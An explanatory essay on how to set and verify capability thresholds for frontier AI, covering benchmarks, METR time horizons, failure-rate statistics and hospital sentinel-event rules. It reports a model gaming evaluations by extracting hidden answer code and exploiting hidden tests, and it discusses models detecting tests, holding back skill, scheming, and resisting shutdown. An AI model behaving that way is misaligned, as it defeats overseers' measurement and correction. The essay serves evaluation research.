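The most serious weakness of perplexity is that it doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases ability without lowering the score. Mowshowitz points out that on OpenAI's own graph, pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. A limit set in 2023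 modestly below GPT-4's score could have let through almost every model OpenAI released until 2026.

The scores began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. During the period, OpenAI changed how its models split text, and Mowshowitz reports that the company admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but does not rule it out. Raschka, who is more impressed by how closely the score still follows real-world performance, would like to see the scores plotted against training compute. That graph would help show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods, and therefore how much a compute limit and a perplexity limit would differ in practice.

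PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. If a model raises the probability of a correct token from 60% to 90%, its perplexity falls even though it would have chosen that token anyway. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily stay within a limit by making the score worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, though he agrees that sabotaging the score on a known test set would be trivial.

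Both of them think a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, because a company that has agreed not to train stronger models can still keep improving its algorithms, and the agreement may collapse when a rival steals the improved algorithms. A cap on computing power slows that research too. Compute is a bad guide to how dangerous any one model is, but that matters less when the aim is to slow research.

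For now, perplexity seems most useful as an alert threshold within one developer's series of models. The developer knows a model's perplexity before later training begins, and an unusually large drop is a reason to plan more tests, without any need for comparison with rivals. Mowshowitz also cares most, at first, about how scores change within a family of models, and he wants every frontier developer to publish its own scores.

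### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, like the invented company's 200 questions. If the tasks resemble steps in an attack, the score is a better guide to danger than compute or perplexity, which can't distinguish skill in chemistry from skill in poetry. But even these scores can't fully separate dangerous skills from beneficial ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), biological skills that speed up drug discovery may also make weapons easier to develop.

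The main problem with benchmarks is that models soon saturate them. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, scoring so near the top that the tests could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Scores on more recent tests have risen faster. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in March 2026, when the best model it tested scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's neutral test software and 99.9% with different software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

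A threshold works only in the middle of a test's range. Near the bottom, a model can improve a great deal before its score moves, and near the top, a model slightly over the limit scores almost the same as one far over it. Models may now cross that middle range in less than a year. If scores on the company's questions had risen as fast as scores on ARC-AGI-3, one model could have scored far below the 35% alert and the next well above the 50% limit, with no warning in between.

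Harder tests give scores room to rise again, for a while. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November that covers eleven fields, including cybersecurity and biology, and on which the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that every model scored zero in law and that the makers will update the test every three to six months. Updates keep a test hard, but a threshold set on one version, such as 30%, can't be applied to the next until experts have worked out again what a given score implies for an attacker.

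### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what the company's formula required, which is how much a model adds to a person's chance of success. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. The research group Active Site published the most relevant example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

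In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

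That is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed at such work. But the trial was too small to distinguish no effect from a doubling. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 people in each group. The trial also did not test skilled scientists, or groups with a year to spend and a reason to persist, and its models were out of date by the time the results appeared.

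A developer about to launch a model can't wait months for a trial. But trials can still help developers infer an attacker's chances of success from a test score, a step for which the company had to rely on its experts' judgment. If researchers run trials on several older models and compare the uplift with the models' benchmark scores, they can check whether people with higher-scoring models do better. If they do, developers could use the benchmark on new models with more confidence, at least until those models score beyond the range the trials covered.

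### Task length

METR's time horizon expresses ability as a length of time. The organisation gives software tasks to people and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives the model an even chance. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

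Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks and estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The horizon for 80% success was only about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model would still complete nearly 30% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Which success rate matters depends on the danger. A low rate may be enough for someone who can try many times with no penalty, but a system that has to evade the police for months needs a very high one.

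METR used the horizon to assess two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources and resist shutdown on its own. It projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable projections stayed under 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon was below what a model would need to cause a catastrophe by either route. Twenty hours is therefore a level METR considered low-risk, not a danger threshold. METR described the dangerous level in words, as nearly full automation of engineering work with minimal oversight.

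Even so, 20 hours is a useful trial value for a threshold, because models came near it within months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said whether the model was above or below 20 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had very few long tasks, that testers had often guessed how long those would take people, and that models were close to saturating the whole set.

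In June 2026, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A developer with a limit of 20 hours could have reported the model as well below the limit or at more than 13 times the limit. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the result only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

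There are arguments for both rules. A model that gets the answer by cheating has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its engineering skill. But the ability to find and exploit flaws in its environment matters a great deal to the risk of AI acting outside human control. A developer using the horizon as a threshold should probably report both figures, and it must specify beforehand which one triggers the action.

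Critics also doubt that the horizon describes real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically marked tests favour tasks that are tidier than actual research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR had accepted part of this point in 2025, when it noted that AI agents could solve hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It therefore treats its estimates as rough upper bounds. For a tripwire, an overestimate is the safer mistake, though it may force a company to delay a harmless model.

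METR published a new version of its time-horizon measurement in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon in hours would hide that difference, so a threshold for automated research probably needs a separate measure of judgment. That measure will be slower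 and easier to dispute because people have to mark the tasks.

### Why a low score may mislead

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

Sometimes a developer's safeguards lower a model's score. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on GDPx, and that Astra moves from third place to first when the benchmark's makers exclude the three fields where the filters intervened. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which the makers attribute to looser filters. Such scores fairly describe what an ordinary customer can get from the product, but they don't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which depends on what it could do if someone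 stole it or got round the filters. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without such filters as well as the final one.

The surrounding software can matter as much as the filters. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one software setup and 99.9% with another. The developer's own software doesn't always get the best result. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, than in METR's software, with an estimated horizon of under an hour in Codex. METR also gave the model up to 32 million tokens for each attempt and found little improvement beyond 5 million, which makes a low score more credible.

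An outside tester can't detect some causes of a low score. For the same evaluation, METR relied on OpenAI's statements that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR said it had not verified these statements. A tester can search for better methods, but can't know whether the developer has found some and not shared them.

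Researchers have also found that some models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use and may behave differently when they do. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back its skill may appear to be below a capability threshold it has already crossed. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the written reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but called its evidence weak. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as their perplexity falls, so the tests for a threshold would become less reliable as models improve and get closer to it.

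### When nobody can rule it out

One response to these problems is to change what the developer has to prove. An ordinary threshold requires safeguards once tests show that a model has the dangerous ability, while a "cannot rule out" rule requires them unless tests show that it does not. Anthropic applied its stricter protections on this basis in May 2025, and OpenAI used the same phrase in August 2026 about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities.

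The invented company's model scored 104 out of 200, or 52%, against a limit of 50%. If the questions are a random sample of everything the company might have asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 59%. To show that a model is above the limit, the whole interval must lie above 50%, which takes at least 114 correct answers. To show that it is below the limit takes 86 or fewer. When a score from 87 to 113 shows neither, the ordinary rule lets the company launch without filters, but the "cannot rule out" rule does not.

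The rule also gives the company a reason to test more, because uncertainty counts against the company. With 800 questions, it could clear a model that scored 46.5%, instead of needing 43%. Under the ordinary rule, a short, careless test helps the company, because a wide interval makes it hard to prove that the model is over the limit.

Asking more questions reduces only sampling error. If better prompts and tools would typically add 10 percentage points, the model must score no more than about 33% on the company's 200 questions before the company can say it is below the limit. A "cannot rule out" rule therefore needs to state both a confidence level and an allowance for weak elicitation. Otherwise, a company can decide for itself how much doubt is reasonable.

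Outside testers can't easily take over the job from developers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to examine what it might do for AI research. METR said it did not intend the work to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. A limited evaluation like this one can't clear a model under a "cannot rule out" rule, so the burden stays with the developer.

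The drawback is that the rule can end up applying to every new model. As models saturate the tests, developers can no longer rule anything out, and the safeguards become permanent. Permanent safeguards are tolerable if the rule requires only a filter that inconveniences a few biologists. But if it requires a long pause, the company's evaluators will face the pressure that Karnofsky described, and the easiest way to relieve it will be to claim more certainty than their tests support.

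## How can a threshold be set and checked without data on the harm?

A "cannot rule out" rule requires a developer to show that a danger is absent, but the worst harms have few or no past cases. The invented company wants to keep the yearly chance of a biological attack with its model's help below 1 in 10,000, but it has no record of such attacks and its model is new. It can still run tests, and it hopes that nothing goes wrong in them.

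### What a clean record can show

Suppose the company wants to know how often its model will give out dangerous laboratory advice once it is on sale. Staff run 3,000 test conversations and find no such advice. If the model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

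(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At ten million customer conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day, and the tests can't rule it out.

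| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. A run with no failures can't distinguish between these possibilities. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

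The same arithmetic applies to safeguard thresholds. If a red team makes 50 independent attempts and never succeeds, it has shown only that fewer than about 6% of such attempts would get past the safeguards. When the company worked back from a tolerable level of harm, it assumed that 5% of malicious groups would get past its filters. Supporting that figure would take about 60 failed attempts with no successes, each as persistent as a real group's. If its model added 1 in 1,000 to an attacker's chances, the company would need a stricter figure of 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 such attempts to support.

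### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of what will happen after launch. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a serious attempt to extract dangerous advice. A random sample of 3,000 conversations then contains about three such attempts. If the model refuses all three, the company can say with 95% confidence only that attackers succeed less than 63% of the time. The company could write its own 3,000 attacks, but its staff would be guessing at how real attackers phrase their requests, and real attackers change tactics when an attempt fails.

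In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues add that most evaluations cover too few situations and that models can generally tell when they are being tested, so a clean record may make a model look safer than it is.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 conversations consist of 30 questions, each reworded 100 times, the model may handle every version of a question in the same way. In the worst case, the company has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

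Whoever marks the tests, human or machine, has to recognise a failure. If the marker misses half the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The marker's error rate is hard to measure when dangerous answers are rare.

Finally, the company has to launch the same version of the system that it tested. If it finds a failure on test 2,000, patches the model and runs another 1,000 clean tests, only those last 1,000 count for the new version. The patch may have introduced a fault that the earlier tests could not have found.

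### Reliability that nobody can prove

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when software took over functions that an aircraft can't fly without. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000. One failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

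They also considered whether the tester could fix each bug, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years because the rarest bugs take longest to find.

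Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a period of perfect operation. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. If we apply the formula to tests instead of hours, the company's 3,000 clean conversations give it a 95% chance of getting through only the next 158 without a failure.

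Someone who starts with a strong belief that the system is safe can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength comes from that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an engineer who wants to claim a median life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing has to more or less believe in the million hours from the start.

The best-known modern version concerns self-driving cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the formula behind the rule of three to calculate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate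 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a developer can measure their rate sooner. In an exchange about the RAND report, one engineer concluded from its graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the self-driving cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. A developer who uses crashes to estimate deaths also has to assume that a machine's crashes are about as deadly as a person's. An AI company that uses minor misbehaviour as a proxy for catastrophe makes a similar assumption with less evidence.

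Engineers sometimes try to get around these limits by combining safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 dangerous request in 1,000, and they fail independently, only 1 in a million will get past both. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that failures are usually not independent, because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another. Suppose 1 dangerous request in 1,000 uses a rare code that neither filter can read, and both filters catch everything else. The two filters together then miss 1 in 1,000, the same as either one alone.

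Computing has become much cheaper since then, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made very long tests feasible. They now doubted whether the simulated conditions were right and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. They also denied having set any universal numerical limit on what testing could show. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more optimistic and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

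A threshold has to set a limit that the available test can check. If a company promises a failure rate below one in a billion, it can't show that it has met that limit, so its launch decision will rest on something else. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to say so openly. They suggested that a society could leave such a system unused, use it with limited confidence, or accept a looser requirement for its first years, as a political decision about risk. For the company, a looser requirement might mean a small first release. If that release handled 10,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean at most about 10 failures a day while the company gathered better evidence.

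### Extrapolating from near-failures

The rule of three does not account for how close each test came to failure. A model may refuse one request every time and another only 99 times in 100, but a tester who makes each request once will probably record two refusals.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this neglected information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look only at the requests with the highest probabilities, because most of the risk usually comes from those.

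As the number of requests grows, the highest elicitation probability among them rises in a fairly regular way. If p is the highest probability among n requests, their method assumes that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n, so every tenfold increase in requests divides −ln p by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two, so the exponent halves at each step and p rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹.

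| Number of requests | Chance that the worst request succeeds | How the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A company that made each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. It would still learn from the forecast that someone making 100,000 similar requests would probably find one that causes a failure one time in ten.

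To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the word probabilities of four versions of Claude to calculate how likely each version was to reply with a particular harmful sentence, so they didn't have to sample millions of answers. They then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

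The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 did so 86% of the time. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

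The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which can be high even when no single request looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%. When the researchers started from 1,000 requests, the average error of these forecasts was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These results are useful to a developer who would otherwise have only a clean record. A tripwire based on the method would need a safety margin of at least tenfold, and even that would not cover the worst misses. The forecasts reached at most a thousand times beyond the test sample, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would be a millionfold step. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue that far, but they did not check. They also did not study changes in what users ask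 or attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

Other researchers have found ways to measure the small probabilities themselves with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version, each appearance counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request. The rule of three would need 30,000 samples with no failures to set a bound that low. The method works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real one, because a kind of failure that it rarely shows will barely affect the estimate.

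A tester still has to decide which prompts deserve this attention. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a few early answers and similarities between prompts to rank those that haven't yet produced a failure.

### Borrowing data from earlier systems

Developers have no usage data for a new model before release, but its predecessor may have millions of users. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off at a certain point. They have the new model write the next reply and check it for misbehaviour. Because the requests are real, the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested, and the researchers don't have to imagine every way it might fail.

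The method has done well at forecasting ordinary misbehaviour. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog summary, reports that OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from a series of GPT-5 models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about a factor of ten. In the study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

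A developer can also publish such a forecast before launch and compare it with what happens, a direct check that few other methods in this field allow. But a good record on common faults is weak evidence about catastrophes, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation loses resolution as events become rare. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had been clean, by the rule of three that result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3 in a million, or 23 failures a day at ten million uses a day.

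The approach assumes that people will ask the new model for the same things as the old one. They may not, because a more capable model attracts harder tasks and more ambitious attackers. If the old model used tools to edit files or search the web, the tester also has to recreate those files and pages as they were, which Williams and colleagues call the hardest case.

Outsiders can rarely repeat the work. OpenAI acknowledges that real conversations are private, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Outside auditors can start with public collections of chats, but these don't represent a company's traffic.

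A company might borrow a simpler fact from the past, that its earlier models caused no disaster. Littlewood and Strigini show how little this proves. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After five safe models, there is a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth is unsafe. Reducing that to 1 in 100 would take 98 safe models. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume the new model is similar to the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and a company usually releases a new AI model because it can do things the last one couldn't.

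### Asking experts

Some inputs don't come from any test, so the company had to guess how many malicious groups would use its model and how much a model with a given score would raise their chances of success. The usual remedy is structured expert judgement. In the Delphi surveys that Campos and colleagues suggest, each expert writes down an estimate alone, then sees the others' estimates and reasons, and revises. Working alone at first keeps the most senior or most confident person from setting the answer.

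The method for combining the estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose three experts put the added chance of success at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,700, and most of it comes from the first expert's estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 1 in 22,000. A company that picks the averaging rule after seeing the estimates can change the combined estimate by a factor of about eight.

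An organiser can test the experts on questions whose answers it already knows or will soon learn, such as the results of an unpublished uplift trial. If the experts give 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the organiser should widen the experts' other ranges or give more weight to the experts who did better. This assumes that someone who predicts trial results well is also good at predicting attacks, which nobody can check until attacks occur.

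Experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities, so their ranges may well be too narrow or centered on the wrong value. Even specialists such as Cotra have underestimated AI ability, although forecasts of ability can eventually be checked against what happens.

One response is to assign the risk to a band instead of giving a single probability. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others in which assessors go through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, trace how each could lead to harm, choose a band and write down their assumptions. Bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they make it harder to derive an exact cut-off. If a band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the limit lies inside it, the company has to decide in advance which end to compare with the limit. Using the higher end is safer and gives the company a reason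 to pay for better evidence.

### Skills that come first

A company can also watch for the abilities a model would need to do something dangerous. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, calls these "but for" skills because the action would be impossible without them. It arranges them in zones that run from basic abilities towards an unacceptable risk. Apollo wants developers to report each skill to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find it, and to use these skills as more fine-grained tripwires in their safety policies.

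Testers can measure a necessary skill without waiting for the harm or running a realistic attack. If a plan needs five steps and the model manages one of them only 2% of the time, it can't complete the whole plan more than 2% of the time, however good it is at the others. This limit holds whether or not the steps are independent, so it avoids the mistake of multiplying the five rates together as if they were independent.

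Having all five skills is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine them. A precursor is therefore better for clearing a model or triggering preparation than for proving danger. The 2% bound also no longer holds if the attacker can do the difficult step without help, or if there is another route to the same result. In the company's biological scenario, a missing laboratory skill would give some reassurance about novices working alone but little about a group that includes a trained biologist.

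Apollo Research applies the idea to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, but calls the example illustrative and incomplete. A chart of zones gives early warning only if models acquire the skills in roughly the charted order and testers detect them one at a time. If one release adds several skills, the company could go from the first zone to the last between two tests.

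### Placing the alert early enough

The alert threshold deals with this timing problem, and it needs data only on ability, which developers have in abundance. Suppose a measured ability doubles every T months. After L months it will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/T). To stay at or below a limit for those L months, the ability must start no higher than:

alert = limit × 2^(−L/T)

L is the time the company needs to prepare, plus the gap between tests. The gap counts because a model may cross the alert level the day after a test, and the company won't find out until the next one. If the filters take four months to build and the company tests every two months, L is six months.

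An example of a threshold, with the number chosen only for illustration, is a limit of 40 hours on METR's time horizon. Published estimates of the horizon's doubling time include four months and seven months.

| L | Alert if ability doubles every 4 months | Alert if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 hours | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| 12 months | 5 hours | 12 hours |

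If the company assumes a doubling time T of seven months and sets its alert at 22 hours, but the true doubling time is four months, it will reach the limit about three and a half months after the alert instead of six. An early alert means building filters sooner than necessary, which is usually less harmful than reaching the limit without them. This is a reason to use the shortest doubling time that the evidence supports.

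A percentage can't keep doubling, so the invented company has to convert its test score into odds. A score of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. If the odds of a correct answer double every seven months and L is six months, the company should set the alert at odds of 0.55 to 1, or a score of about 36%, close to the 35% suggested earlier. If the odds double every four months, it should set the alert at 26%.

The formula assumes exact measurement and smooth growth. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. If the company compares the top of such an interval with its 14-hour alert, a model with a central estimate of 2.6 hours will trigger the alert. Ability also rises in jumps, because users and testers get a new model only every few months. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of a model released two and a half months earlier, and at that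 pace the six-month alert for a 40-hour limit would be about 5 hours.

An alert set that low may go off as soon as the company adopts it. The company can fix this by shortening L, since it has no control over T. If it builds and tests the filters in advance, so that switching them on takes two weeks, and runs its tests every six weeks, L falls to about two months. With a doubling time of four months, the company can then safely raise the alert from 14 hours to 28.

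## When should the trigger be an event instead of a number?

An early alert works for something a company can measure repeatedly, such as a test score, but some dangers don't produce a series of readings. If a customer gets usable instructions for a pathogen out of the invented company's model, the company learns of a single case, and it can't wait for enough cases to calculate a rate. Hospitals have had formal rules for responding to single cases since the 1990s, and their record gives some idea of what an event trigger can achieve.

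### Sentinel events in American healthcare

The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines a sentinel event in hospitals mainly by the harm to the patient, but some events on its list count regardless of the outcome. Operating on the wrong patient is a sentinel event even if it does little damage, and so is sending a baby home with the wrong family. Other entries include a number, such as a radiotherapy dose more than 25% above the planned dose.

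After a sentinel event, an accredited organisation must stabilise the patient, tell the patient and family what happened, notify its leaders and start investigating immediately. It must finish analysing the causes and complete a plan to correct them within 45 business days of learning of the event. If staff are unsure whether an event meets the definition, they have to analyse it anyway.

The policy does not require a hospital to close a ward or stop an operation. A sentinel event doesn't affect accreditation either, although a wilful failure to respond can. Organisations don't have to report the event to the Joint Commission, which tells its inspectors not to search for sentinel events on their visits. These rules give hospitals less reason to hide events, but they also leave the true number unknown. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) warns readers not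 to draw conclusions about frequency or trends, because reporting is voluntary, so after thirty years the Commission's data can't show whether the policy has reduced harm.

The investigations may also be ineffective. *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which most of the solutions investigators proposed were weak and unlikely to prevent a repeat.

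Experts have also reached little consensus on what should be on the list, as *Defining healthcare never events to effect system change* (Zaslow, Fortier and colleagues, 2022) found. More than 30 American states have rules based on a list from the National Quality Forum, a nonprofit that sets healthcare standards, but some changed its definitions, which makes national trends hard to follow. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) gives detailed guidance on borderline cases and a shared list of 28 events, which the Commission will adopt in January 2027. Nineteen of the events require harm to a patient. The other nine count "regardless of the outcome", including taking an unapproved device into the room with an MRI scanner. Rules like these nine are the better model for AI because they can trigger before anyone gets hurt.

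### Never events in England

In 2009, the National Health Service in England introduced "never events", incidents it considers "wholly preventable" because strong national safeguards exist. One occurrence should therefore mean that a hospital failed to apply those safeguards. The English definition depends on whether staff could have prevented the incident, and many never events cause no serious lasting harm, although Zaslow and colleagues treat the term as a synonym for sentinel events.

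In 2024 NHS England examined the safeguards behind each item on its list of never events. It counted a safeguard as strong if it removed the hazard, replaced it with something safer, or used a physical design that made the mistake difficult. Training and checklists did not qualify, because they depend on people behaving correctly every time. The types of never event that had become less common were largely those with strong safeguards, while the number of events with weak safeguards had hardly changed.

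Its clearest success was a fall in the number of patients who needed oxygen but were connected to air by mistake, from 50 in 2018/19 to 8 in 2022/23. NHS England thinks the likely cause was an order to remove almost all air flowmeters (the devices staff had wrongly connected patients to), rather than the mistake being on the list.

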